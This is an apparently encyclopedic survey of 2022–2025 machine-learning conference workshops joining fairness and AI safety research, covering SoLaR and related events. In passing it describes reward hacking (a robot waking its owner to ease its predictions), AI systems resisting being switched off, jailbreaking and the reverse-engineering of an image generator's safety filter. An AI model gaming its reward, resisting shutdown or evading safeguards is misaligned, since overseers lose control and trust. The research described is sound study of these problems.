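# Workshops on responsible language modelling and sociotechnical AI safety at machine-learning conferences, 2022–2025

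## What a conference workshop is, and which two research communities were to meet

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, publish mainly at large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). COLM (the Conference on Language Modeling) was first held in 2024. Each also hosts workshops, which are one-day events that independent teams propose and run alongside the main programme.

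Between 2022 and 2025, several teams used this format to bring together two research communities. The FATE community (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI) mainly studies the harm that systems already in use do to people and groups. The AI safety community mainly works on keeping capable systems reliable and under human control, including to prevent catastrophe. The main example is the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research workshop (SoLaR), held at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024 and at COLM in 2025.

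### How a workshop comes about

A workshop starts as a short proposal. For NeurIPS 2023, teams had until 31 May to submit at most three pages on the subject, speakers and expected attendance, plus two more about the organizers. That year's workshop chairs, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023), explained in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* that they would appoint reviewers to assess each proposal in writing, then choose the workshops by consensus rather than simply adding up scores. Successful teams would hear on 5 July. They could then publish a call for papers, which describes the workshop's subjects and how it reviews submissions, and had until 27 October to tell authors whether their papers were accepted.

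The workshops took place on 15 and 16 December and lasted seven to nine hours. Organizers typically divide that time among invited talks, short talks by authors of accepted papers, a panel or two, and poster sessions, where authors stand beside a printed summary of their work and answer questions. The rules barred organizers from giving talks at their own workshop but let them moderate panels. Organizers therefore shape the program indirectly, by writing the call for papers and choosing reviewers and speakers.

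Conferences reject most workshop proposals. NeurIPS accepted 58 of 167 in 2023, after collecting at least three reviews of each (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*). ICLR expanded to two days of workshops in 2025, which helped it accept 40 of 122 proposals, up from 20 of 103 the year before (Sui, Alquier and colleagues, *Workshops at ICLR 2025*).

The NeurIPS criteria for 2023 covered the importance of the topic, the room for discussion, the quality of the speakers, the experience of the team, and diversity, which the chairs took to include diversity of viewpoint. The diversity criterion favours a workshop that joins two fields, but other parts of the guidance make one harder to propose. The chairs complained that many past proposals had been too broad, and they doubted that any workshop needed more than five or six organizers, since a long list looked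 like name-dropping or names added for an appearance of diversity. A team that wants to include both communities will tend to choose a broad subject and list many organizers. NeurIPS has since made the limit strict, rejecting any proposal with more than eight organizers (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*).

COLM was more openly welcoming to this kind of event. Its *Call for Workshops* for October 2025 named two purposes, first "building new communities and connections" and second giving junior researchers and underrepresented groups a way in. The organizers preferred workshops that gather people around an emerging area to ones on topics the main conference already covers well. There were only eight to ten slots. A team that had run its workshop before had to include a "post-mortem" in its proposal, covering what went well, how many people came,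 and why it was worth doing again.

Papers at these workshops are usually non-archival, meaning that they do not enter the published proceedings. COLM asked for this in its call, and NeurIPS now makes it a rule for all its workshops. This strongly affects what people submit, because computer science conferences generally refuse work that has already appeared in another conference's proceedings. At a non-archival workshop, researchers can present a half-finished result, get criticism at the poster session, and submit a better version elsewhere later. For 2026, ICLR encouraged every workshop to add a track for tiny or short papers, partly to attract late-breaking work of this sort.

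The same arrangement suits people from outside computer science. A legal scholar or a philosopher usually needs a journal article, and journals too ask for unpublished work. FAccT (2025), the main FATE conference, presented its own non-archival option as a way to accommodate fields that typically publish in journals, and its instructions to authors mention law reviews in particular. The arrangement can make it harder to find out later what a workshop achieved, however, because the NeurIPS chairs let each organizing team decide whether accepted papers stay publicly available.

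### FATE

FATE's own conference grew out of workshops. In December 2014, Hardt and Barocas ran a one-day workshop at NIPS called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which supplied the first three letters of the acronym. They were responding to a report for President Obama that had warned that decisions made with large data sets could discriminate unintentionally. They asked technical questions with legal implications. How can a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, be accurate without being discriminatory? Which formal properties should count as fairness? Does a classifier stay accurate once the people it judges know which signals it uses? Can an outsider test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

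By February 2018, research on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing had its own conference at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 expected attendees. The organizers called it FAT* and renamed it FAccT after the 2020 meeting. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the central venue for scholars in the area. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), also began in 2018.

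Some of the evidence in this field is mathematical. One of the two best papers at the first FAccT conference, in 2018, quantified how much accuracy a classifier loses when its designers constrain it to be fair. Much of the evidence is empirical. In its call for that conference, FAccT asked for results of algorithm audits, in which researchers probe a system and document how it behaves, and for user studies on whether explanations of a system's decisions help people. The range has widened since. FAccT (2026) sorted its accepted papers by main focus and counted 115 on evaluation, 78 on people's experiences and interactions with systems, 40 on power and practice, 32 on development and deployment, and 30 each on law and policy and on normative foundations.

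FATE researchers often call their subject sociotechnical, meaning that they treat an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. The other best paper of 2018, for example, is about a risk model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses in its child protection service. When someone phones a hotline to report suspected maltreatment, the model estimates the risk and a county employee decides whether to investigate. A narrowly technical study would check how accurate the estimates are and whether the errors fall evenly across racial groups. A sociotechnical study would also examine who tends to get reported, what the county's records hold about poorer families, when employees override the score, and how an investigation affects parents who have done nothing wrong. In FAccT's press release, program committee co-chair Sorelle Friedler praised the paper for combining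 statistical assessment with social context.

### AI safety

AI safety starts from a different worry, that a system may competently pursue something other than what its designers meant. ICLR's page for the 2019 workshop *Safe Machine Learning* sorts the field's problems into three groups. Specification means stating the system's purpose correctly. Robustness means making the system keep working under conditions that differ from its training. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system once it runs. Alignment, now the field's dominant term, belongs mostly to specification. It means making an AI system act as its designers, users or society intend, and people dispute whose intentions should count.

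In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, which only approximates what the designer wants. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, retells a case from a paper by David Krueger and colleagues in which a household robot, whose job is to predict whether its owner will want coffee, could wake the owner early because that makes the prediction easier. The robot would score well on its own measure without any malfunction. Safety researchers expect such problems to get worse as systems get better at finding shortcuts. They also study whether a system might learn to resist being switched off if interruptions reduce its reward.

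AI safety has no obvious counterpart to FAccT. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used the proceedings of FAccT and AIES to represent AI ethics research. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety, and new safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts, so they extended an earlier collection with papers by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Safety research also uses different kinds of evidence. The alignment papers in Krakovna's report include experiments in simplified simulated worlds, a mathematical guarantee for an algorithm that avoids irreversible mistakes by handing some decisions to an advisor, and a proposal for regulation. Few of these papers could cite a case of a deployed system hurting someone, because the systems they dealt with did not exist yet.

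### Why the two had grown apart

By 2020 people commonly described the split as near-term versus long-term concerns, a label that Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought was harmful. They described hostility between the two camps. The near-term camp dismissed long-term worries as overblown and a distraction, while some in the long-term camp held that their own problems were far more important.

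Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the label combined four separate choices: whether to study present or much more advanced systems, whether to look at immediate or distant effects, how much speculation to accept, and whether to prioritize very large harms. One choice need not determine the others. For example, someone can study today's algorithms and worry that the injustice they cause will last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own work near that position because they thought others had neglected it.

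Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example of the harm done by the idea of two camps is an exchange about Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the most prominent case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied with survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell then pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem is today, and that the idea of two camps helped to hide this.

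Discussion can clear up a misreading like Etzioni's, but part of the dispute between safety and ethics researchers is over resources and is much harder to resolve that way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) distinguishes two complaints. Critics of safety make the "distraction argument", that focusing on improbable catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalized communities suffer now, and so postpones justice until the speculative risks have been dealt with. Critics of ethics make the "scoping argument", questioning whether its recommendations are tractable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding.

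Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in the summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), proposed that the two communities cooperate anyway through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The two communities' technical subjects also overlap, since ethics researchers who ask for transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability both face models whose inner workings nobody understands well.

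### Two attempts in 2019

The Safe Machine Learning workshop met at ICLR in New Orleans in May 2019. Krakovna, one of its organizers, said a main goal was to bring together the near-term and long-term safety communities. SafeAI, a workshop in Honolulu that January, had a similar aim, described in its call as bridging short-term with long-term issues. Safe ML's organizers put fairness under specification, next to reward hacking. The grouping makes sense because a hiring model that reproduces old prejudice and a robot that games its reward both optimize something their designers would reject. A list of names on the Safe ML website, apparently the reviewers, includes Solon Barocas and Joshua Kroll of the FATE community as well as Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment.

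The workshop accepted 35 papers. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, because half of the near-term submissions were on that subject. Five dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, and two with fairness. The near-term work was therefore far more about robustness than FATE. About 100 people attended. The panels agreed that progress on interpretability would help with every safety problem, and one panel asked for more input from social scientists on definitions of fairness. There was also a warning that solutions may not carry over between near-term and long-term problems, even when the problems look alike.

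Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics took place at NeurIPS on Friday 13 December of the same year. Rubinov, Kondor and colleagues wrote in *Minding the Gap* that fairness, ethics and safety draw on different disciplines and use the same words with different meanings, so conversations go wrong before anyone reaches a real disagreement. Their remedy was discussion, and the schedule on the workshop's website lists five discussion panels, an interview with Meredith Whittaker, a group activity and only one named invited talk, by Yoshua Bengio. The organizers wanted to put technical and non-technical researchers on the same panels and to move beyond each field's standard puzzles: risk scores for fairness, the trolley problem for ethics, and, for safety, the imaginary machine that turns the world into paperclips.

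Unlike at Safe ML, most of the panellists came from FATE, social science or advocacy, and few if any were then known for work on alignment. Kroll, who was on the Safe ML list, sat on the first panel, but the two workshops had few such links. Each workshop had invited both communities but mostly drawn the one its organizers already knew, and neither was about language models.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text). People who had been arguing about risk scores and hypothetical superintelligence could now question the same program. Lin and colleagues received many strong proposals about language models for the next NeurIPS.

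## How workshop themes moved from machine learning in general to language models

Workshop descriptions mentioned language models before ChatGPT, though at first only in passing. In July 2021 Chaowei Xiao, Anima Anandkumar, Dawn Song, Bo Li and six colleagues ran a workshop at ICML. *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, its description on the ICML site, begins with the growing use of machine learning in decisions and safety-critical tasks, then turns directly to the harm it can do. Nine months later six of the ten organisers took the workshop to ICLR. They kept the opening almost word for word but inserted a passage on foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other people build applications. Their examples were BERT, Google's model for analysing text, and GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator and a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT.

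### Fairness, security and privacy at ICLR 2022

The ICLR workshop *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* met online on 29 April 2022. It had twelve organizers, several of them best known for work on attacking machine-learning models. In their call for ICLR (2022), they invited researchers from "machine learning, fairness & ethics, security, privacy, etc." and complained that most work took up fairness, privacy, transparency and interpretability separately. They also thought much of the theory was hard to apply to real systems and much of the applied work had no theory behind it. The systems they had in mind included résumé screening, pretrial release, face recognition and self-driving cars. They did not list AI safety or alignment among the communities or topics.

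The passage on foundation models had little effect on the programme. None of the six topics in the call mentions them, and only one of the 28 titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2022) names language models. That paper is about identifying the words in a text that most influenced a model's prediction. One of the two best papers tested how well programs recognize three-dimensional shapes from flawed scanner data. The other proved a fairness guarantee for federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data.

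Seven of the 28 titles mention fairness or debiasing. A paper by Yiqiao Liao and Parinaz Naghizadeh gives a good idea of what fairness research meant here. They supposed that a firm trains a classifier on past decisions in which somebody wrongly rated qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They then asked which definitions of fairness still work. Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group:

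P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Here Ŷ is the classifier's decision, with 1 for acceptance, and A is the person's group. Equalized odds also takes into account Y, whether the person is really qualified. It requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and that unqualified people do too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

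Liao and Naghizadeh proved that demographic parity is robust to this kind of error in the training data but equalized odds is not. This is probably because only the formula for equalized odds contains Y, which the earlier decision-makers got wrong. Both definitions assume that a program makes a yes-or-no decision about a person whose group is known.

A few papers did connect the subjects that the organizers wanted to connect, such as privacy and fairness. Irem Ergun and colleagues worked on a privacy protocol for federated learning that lets a server combine contributions from many users without seeing any single one. The protocol sends so much data that people with poor wireless service drop out, which can bias the model against underserved communities. Ergun and colleagues reduced this problem by cutting the traffic by a factor of up to 27 in experiments with up to 100 users.

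### Two workshops on one Friday

In December 2022, five of the ICLR organizers and Linyi Li ran Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) at NeurIPS. On the workshop's website (TSRML, 2022), the organizers called it "the first attempt" to bridge the security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning communities. That is hard to accept, because most of them had brought together nearly the same communities in April, without the game theorists. Their other claim to novelty is more convincing. They wrote that workshops on adversarial robustness covered some of the same attacks but did not make social responsibility their theme.

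NeurIPS's *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML) lists 87 posters, about three times the number of papers at the ICLR workshop. Four titles name a language model or foundation models, and none mentions alignment. Many of the posters cover face recognition, differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person) and image classifiers that resist attack. The workshop met nine days after the release of ChatGPT, but authors had submitted their papers by 5 October, according to TSRML's *Call for Papers* (2022), so the list reflects work from before the release. The organizers named ethics among their communities, yet all eight invited speakers were computer scientists or engineers.

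On the same day, 9 December, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini ran a separate workshop on machine learning safety. It was also online and began at 7:00 Pacific time, fifteen minutes after TSRML. NeurIPS (2022) had scheduled all its virtual workshops for that Friday, so the overlap may not have been deliberate.

The 2022 NeurIPS *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* invited work in four areas: robustness, alignment, monitoring and systemic safety. Robustness and alignment were familiar from earlier safety work. Monitoring meant detecting anomalies, malicious use and unintended functions. Systemic safety meant using machine learning against wider risks, for example to defend against cyberattacks or help public servants make better decisions. The workshop's description does not include fairness, which Krakovna and her fellow organizers had included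 at Safe ML in 2019.

The organizers also offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work bears on existential risk from AI, the risk that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Those authors had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. To the organizers' knowledge, no workshop at a leading machine-learning conference had emphasized existential risk before. In the description they gave NeurIPS, they wrote more cautiously of "long-term and long-tail safety risks".

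A fairness researcher could have entered, because the rules did not require entrants to find the arguments persuasive. But authors could win money for linking their work to human extinction, and there was no equivalent reward for showing how research on reward hacking might help someone denied a loan by a bad classifier. At ICLR in April, "societal impacts" had been one of the four criteria for reviewers, along with relevance, novelty and the quality of the methods.

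The 2022 calls divided the two communities between two workshops, but some people took part in both. Bo Li, an organizer of TSRML, gave a talk at the safety workshop that morning. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how robots learn from people, spoke at the safety workshop at 10:45 and at TSRML at 12:30. Dawn Song, who had helped organize the ICLR workshop, was an organizer of the safety workshop and a co-author of a paper at TSRML. These links mostly involved robustness and security, as did the near-term part of Safe ML in 2019. Researchers can study robustness without taking a side on whether present or future harms matter more.

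The safety workshop's posters were more mixed than its call. Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and found that it tried to block sexual images but ignored violence and gore. FATE researchers do the same kind of audit on products already in use. Piersilvio De Bartolomeis and colleagues reported that certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot fool the model, did worse than ordinary defences on both fairness and accuracy. Other posters were much further from FATE. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that some natural goals, including certain ways of avoiding risk, cannot be written as the single running score that reinforcement learning maximizes.

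### Language models become the subject

SoLaR, which first met in December 2023, had language modelling in its name. For the second edition, the organizers said on the NeurIPS page *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) that they wanted dialogue between the AI safety and FATE communities. Other workshops in these years also focused on language models, but most addressed one community more than the other.

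The Responsible Language Models (ReLM) workshop met in Vancouver on 26 February 2024, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Faiza Khan Khattak and eleven others organized it, with help from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The topics were mostly those of 2022, applied to language models. The organizers listed explainability, privacy and security, bias, robustness, uncertainty and governance. They mentioned language models in the details of every topic except explainability, which had a separate entry for models that people steer by writing prompts. They added hallucination, when a model presents false statements as fact, and concerns about copyright and plagiarism. They invited researchers in natural language processing, fairness specialists, and experts from health care, the media and law. They did not mention alignment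 researchers, although they wanted the use of language models to be "responsible and safe".

One of the talks shows how differently people could use the word "safety". Balaraman Ravindran asked whether language models are ready for Indian legal work and measured them with a Legal Safety Score. The score combines fairness and accuracy, according to the organizers' report on their own event in AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 4* (2024). At the NeurIPS safety workshop of 2022, a speaker using the word would more likely have meant reliability under attack, or a system that does not pursue the wrong goal. Rubinov, Kondor and colleagues had warned about this kind of shared vocabulary in 2019.

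The workshop was small, with 40 submissions, 21 of them accepted, and 68 people registered (Gormely, 2024). *Standardized protocols are key to the responsible deployment of language models* takes its title from the panel, whose members agreed that language models need standard protocols before anyone deploys them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organizers had already listed advocacy for such protocols among the workshop's objectives, and four of the five panellists worked for companies (Roche, Google, Microsoft and Borealis AI). It does suggest that people in industry were willing to ask for rules in public. The report in AIhub also credits the workshop with promoting collaboration between academia and industry, but gives no example.

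The Next Generation of AI Safety workshop met at ICML in Vienna on 26 July 2024. The organizers wanted "safety and alignment" researchers from universities and companies who worked on the newest systems "as they are deployed". On the ICML (2024) site, they asked about content moderation, training methods, synthetic data, the spread of open-source and personalized models, and the trade-off between safety and efficiency. These are practical problems of running a product, unlike the thought experiments that made up much of the safety literature before 2020.

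At least three of the nine organizers of ICML's 2024 workshop *Next Generation of AI Safety* had taken part in at least one of the two 2022 workshops on socially responsible machine learning. Aleksander Mądry gave invited talks at both. Alex Beutel and Ahmad Beirami each co-authored papers at TSRML, Beutel on how the choice of training data affects a model's performance for different groups, and Beirami on training models to be fair. Some of the movement between the communities may therefore have been a change of label, from social responsibility to safety, on work by the same people.

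The programme was mixed too. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who work on alignment, are on two of its 76 author teams, and Adam Gleave, who runs a safety research organization, is on another two. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt co-wrote one paper, and the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, known for her research on implicit bias, is also listed. So the workshop attracted some of the people whom FATE conferences attract, even though its organizers invited only safety and alignment researchers by name. Most of the 76 teams came from ordinary machine learning, however, and the programme doesn't show whether the safety and FATE researchers talked to each other.

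### Fairness researchers revisit their metrics

Awa Dieng of Google DeepMind and four academics organised a workshop that started from fairness and moved towards safety. Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Metrics and Evaluation (AFME), the fifth in a series at NeurIPS, met in Vancouver in December 2024. In *Call for Papers for the Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics*, Dieng (2024) explained that researchers had typically developed fairness metrics for classification, and that large language models and new international regulation were reasons to re-examine them.

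The two definitions that Liao and Naghizadeh tested are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a classifier. When a classifier screens job applicants, an evaluator can count its decisions by group. A chatbot that helps an applicant write a cover letter may write a warmer letter for one name than for another, but it makes no decisions, so there is no acceptance rate to compare. An evaluator first has to turn the text into something countable, perhaps by making the model choose between two fictional applicants, and then the design of the test starts to matter.

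The organizers of NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation* workshop cited research on how a language model's preference for particular tokens, the words or pieces of words in which it reads and writes text, can influence the result of a fairness evaluation. For example, if a model tends to answer "A" whatever the question, a test that always lists the applicant from one group as option A will find favouritism towards that group, even though the model is favouring the letter. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, a TSRML poster from 2022, had already raised a similar concern about templates, which are fixed sentences in which the tester swaps one group's name for another's.

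Dieng's list of topics ends with "red-teaming, alignment, safety and other topics related to algorithmic (un)fairness". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The wording includes safety work only where it bears on fairness. It would cover a paper on whether a chatbot refuses reasonable requests more often when they come in a minority dialect, but not a paper on whether a model might resist being switched off.

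AFME accepted full papers of four to nine pages and one-page abstracts, which made it easier to take part for people who had an idea but no experiment. The organizers also published proceedings, *Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Through the Lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, edited by Rateike, Dieng and colleagues (2024). The proceedings give the date as 14 December, the same Saturday that SoLaR met at the same conference. AFME had fairness researchers discussing alignment and SoLaR was built to join the two fields, so anyone who wanted to attend both had to miss part of one.

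### Foundation models in Mexico City

The workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM) was held on 30 November at the Mexico City site of NeurIPS 2025. Its title combines the vocabulary of the two 2022 workshops on social responsibility with "foundation models", a term that had come up only in passing in April 2022. Canyu Chen, one of the organizers, had presented a paper on fairness and privacy at TSRML. He had also co-written a paper at the ICML safety workshop with Xiao, Song and two more of his future co-organizers, Zhaorun Chen and Jindong Gu. Song was on the new workshop's advising committee. The workshop had fourteen organizers, six more than NeurIPS would allow a year later.

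The call for NeurIPS (2025) is the broadest of the series. The organizers asked for rigorous definitions of fairness, safety, truthfulness, privacy, explainability, robustness and cultural awareness. They listed bias mitigation, defences against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its rules with a clever prompt), watermarks that show where a text came from, and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. They also wanted work on law and regulation, and on ways for communities to help judge risks. Their intended audience was "researchers, practitioners, ethicists, policy-makers, and affected communities", and they welcomed papers from outside computer science.

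The timetable made that hard. Authors had to submit by 3 November and heard back on 7 November, so reviewers had four days to read papers of up to nine pages. The 2022 ICLR organizers had allowed four weeks for four-page papers. Accepted authors then had 23 days to arrange a trip to Mexico City. This schedule suited researchers with a finished manuscript and a travel budget much better than community organizations or legal scholars.

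Seven keynotes covered the range of the call. Yoshua Bengio, who had been the named invited speaker at Minding the Gap in 2019, spoke on the safety and social impact of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Aylin Caliskan spoke on fairness, Denghui Zhang on copyright, and Kush Varshney on industry practice. Diyi Yang, who had spoken about understanding dialects at ICLR in 2022, spoke about making foundation models socially aware. The nine papers that the organizers chose for talks covered a narrower range of subjects, such as red-teaming, hallucination, safety in scientific laboratories, medical question answering, and hidden charges in commercial language models. None has "fairness" or "bias" in its title, whereas two of the six talks by authors at ICLR in 2022 had been about fairness. These numbers are small, and the posters may have been different, but in Mexico City fairness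 came up mainly in the invited talks.

The workshop's website lists no edition for 2026. Newer workshops have moved to AI agents, which act on their own instead of only producing text. The organizers of ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* called it "the first dedicated venue" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of deployed agents, and the series continued at ICML in 2026. The overview of ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026) begins with how agents shape people's dealings with public institutions.

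### What organizers added, renamed and dropped

| Workshop | Organizers | Whom they invited | Size | Language models in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socially Responsible Machine Learning, ICLR, April 2022 | 12, including Xiao, Song and Bo Li | Machine learning, fairness and ethics, security, privacy | 28 papers | One passage on foundation models, none in the topics |
| TSRML, NeurIPS, December 2022 | 6, five of them from the ICLR team | Security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory, machine learning | 87 posters | None in the description, four in poster titles |
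| Machine Learning Safety, NeurIPS, December 2022 | 5, including Hendrycks, Krakovna and Song | Machine-learning researchers | 6 invited talks, $100,000 in prizes | None in the description, several posters |
| ReLM, AAAI, February 2024 | 12, including Khattak | Language-processing researchers, fairness specialists, experts in health, media and law | 21 papers from 40 submissions, 68 registered | The whole subject |
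| Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML, July 2024 | 9, including Kivlichan, Beutel and Mądry | Safety and alignment researchers in universities and companies | 76 teams of authors | The newest AI systems in general |
| AFME, NeurIPS, December 2024 | 5, including Dieng | Researchers on fairness, evaluation and regulation | Full papers and one-page abstracts | A reason to revise the metrics |
| ResponsibleFM, NeurIPS, November 2025 | 14, with 4 advisers | Researchers, practitioners, ethicists, policy-makers, affected communities | 7 keynotes, 9 talks by authors | Foundation models, for text and other media |

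Most of the added topics arose because language models generate open-ended text for anyone who asks. Hallucination, copyright, jailbreaking and watermarks are hardly a concern with a program that only outputs yes or no. The renewed interest in governance has a different source, since the AFME team cited regulation as a reason for its theme and ReLM's organizers wanted to influence policy.

Some work on robustness came to be called jailbreaking. In 2022 the usual attacker altered an image slightly so that a classifier mislabelled it. By 2025 the ResponsibleFM workshop listed "adversarial attacks and jailbreaking" together. In both, an attacker searches for an input that produces an output the developer wanted to rule out. But a picture of a stop sign has a correct label, while the success of a jailbreak depends on someone's decision about what the model should refuse. Security researchers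 who moved to jailbreaking therefore faced a question about values that had mostly not come up in image classification, and that both FATE and alignment researchers had views on. Privacy leaks and machine unlearning also remained workshop topics, under the same names.

Automated decisions about people lost the most attention in the shift to language models. The ICLR text of 2022 opened with résumé screening and pretrial release, and two of that workshop's papers were about algorithmic recourse, which means telling people rejected by a program what they could change to get a different result. Both social-responsibility workshops that year had papers on strategic learning, the study of how people adapt when they know a program is judging them. Neither subject is in the topic lists of ReLM or ResponsibleFM, though ResponsibleFM's organizers did ask for case studies of high-stakes uses in health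 care and social welfare. The newer calls typically concern harm to people who use a model or read its output, whereas much of FATE began with people, such as rejected applicants, who may never have used the system that judged them.

On the safety side, the explicit emphasis on existential risk faded. The ICML organizers of 2024 wrote about deployed systems, and the call for ResponsibleFM lists safety as one of seven qualities of a trustworthy model. This made it easier to include both communities in one call, partly because each one's most distinctive concern had become less prominent in it.

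## How the SoLaR workshops were organized: the teams, the calls and the review tracks

SoLaR's organizers combined the older concerns of both communities in a single call for papers. In 2024 the examples they cited included a critique of the pretrial risk scores that American courts use and a proof about programs that game their rewards. The workshop met three times, at NeurIPS on 16 December 2023 and 14 December 2024, and at COLM in Montreal on 10 October 2025.

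### The organizers

Twelve people organized the first SoLaR workshop, about twice as many as the NeurIPS workshop chairs thought any workshop needed. Usman Anwar and David Krueger head the NeurIPS lists of organizers for both 2023 and 2024. Anwar was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, supervised by Krueger. The Future of Life Institute's profile of Anwar as a 2022 fellow gives his subjects as inverse constrained reinforcement learning, in which a program watches people to work out which limits they follow, and impact regularizers, which penalize a program for side effects. His own website lists his interests as AI safety and alignment. Krueger had worked on alignment for years, and the example of a household robot that wakes its owner early, which Krakovna retold in 2019, comes from one of his papers.

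Four others served in both years. Alan Chan, then at the Montreal research institute Mila, studied AI governance and the harms AI agents might cause. Robert Kirk was a doctoral student at University College London and Xin Chen at ETH Zurich, and both had a background in reinforcement learning. Yawen Duan worked on AI safety. Most of the people who served in both years therefore came from AI safety.

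The other six members of the 2023 team had more varied backgrounds. Samuel Bowman, a language-processing professor at New York University, had moved into alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Roberta Raileanu of Meta came from reinforcement learning. Laura Ruis, at University College London, studied whether language models can infer what a speaker implies, and Kawin Ethayarajh worked on language processing at Stanford. Su Lin Blodgett, of the FATE group at Microsoft Research in Montreal, was the only one of the twelve whose work was clearly in that field.

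All six had left by 2024, and six language-processing researchers replaced them: Yejin Choi and Liwei Jiang of the University of Washington, Valentina Pyatkin of the Allen Institute for AI, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon, Abulhair Saparov of Purdue and Kayo Yin of Berkeley. Sap's work was the closest to FATE. He had shown that hate-speech detectors are more likely to flag posts written in African American English. He, Jiang and Choi had also helped build Delphi, a program that outputs a moral judgment of any action a user describes.

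Most of the newcomers already had ties to the workshop or to each other. Choi had given an invited talk at the first SoLaR. Saparov and Choi had written a research agenda with Anwar and Krueger earlier in 2024. Choi, Jiang, Pyatkin and Sap also co-wrote a paper listed in the 2024 programme on NeurIPS's site. Foerster, an organizer in 2023 but not 2024, is listed beside the panel on the 2024 website, apparently as its moderator.

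The organizers wrote most openly about bringing in FATE the year after they lost their only FATE specialist. The loss matters less than it might, because organizers recruit others and are not allowed to speak themselves. Both teams also asked for papers in law and philosophy, but none of the eighteen people across the two teams was a lawyer or philosopher by profession, so they needed outside help to judge those papers.

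It is unclear who ran the third edition, or whether the original six organizers stayed on. The SoLaR (2025) home page does not list organizers, and the page for authors gives only a shared email address. The home page does not announce a fourth edition.

The text of the 2024 and 2025 home pages names no sponsor either. COLM told prospective organizers that it could not fund workshops and would offer only a few free registrations, which they could pass on to speakers or attendees. Anwar has personal fellowships from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, and from a programme named after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The fellowships are relevant because critics of safety research often object to its funding sources, but they support his own research and are not evidence of who paid for the workshop.

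### Stated aims

In 2023 the organizers described SoLaR as an interdisciplinary gathering to foster responsible and ethical research on language models. They wanted researchers to address risks from the early stages of development and hoped to attract people with a shared commitment to "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety". This list resembles the FATE acronym (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), but with equity in place of ethics and safety added. They also encouraged papers from philosophy, law and policy to promote dialogue about the effects of language models on society. They did not mention separate FATE and safety communities or any distance between them.

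In the 2024 text on the NeurIPS site, the SoLaR organizers said they wanted to highlight new research directions and promote collaboration and dialogue across communities, such as between AI safety and FATE, or between technical researchers and policy people. They also announced a panel on whether it is responsible to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

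This text contains the phrase "proposed herein", so it probably comes from the proposal that the team sent to the conference. People submitting papers would more likely have read the workshop's website, where SoLaR (2024) kept the 2023 description almost word for word. The website showed that the organizers cared about both fairness and safety, but not that they hoped fairness researchers would spend the day talking to safety researchers.

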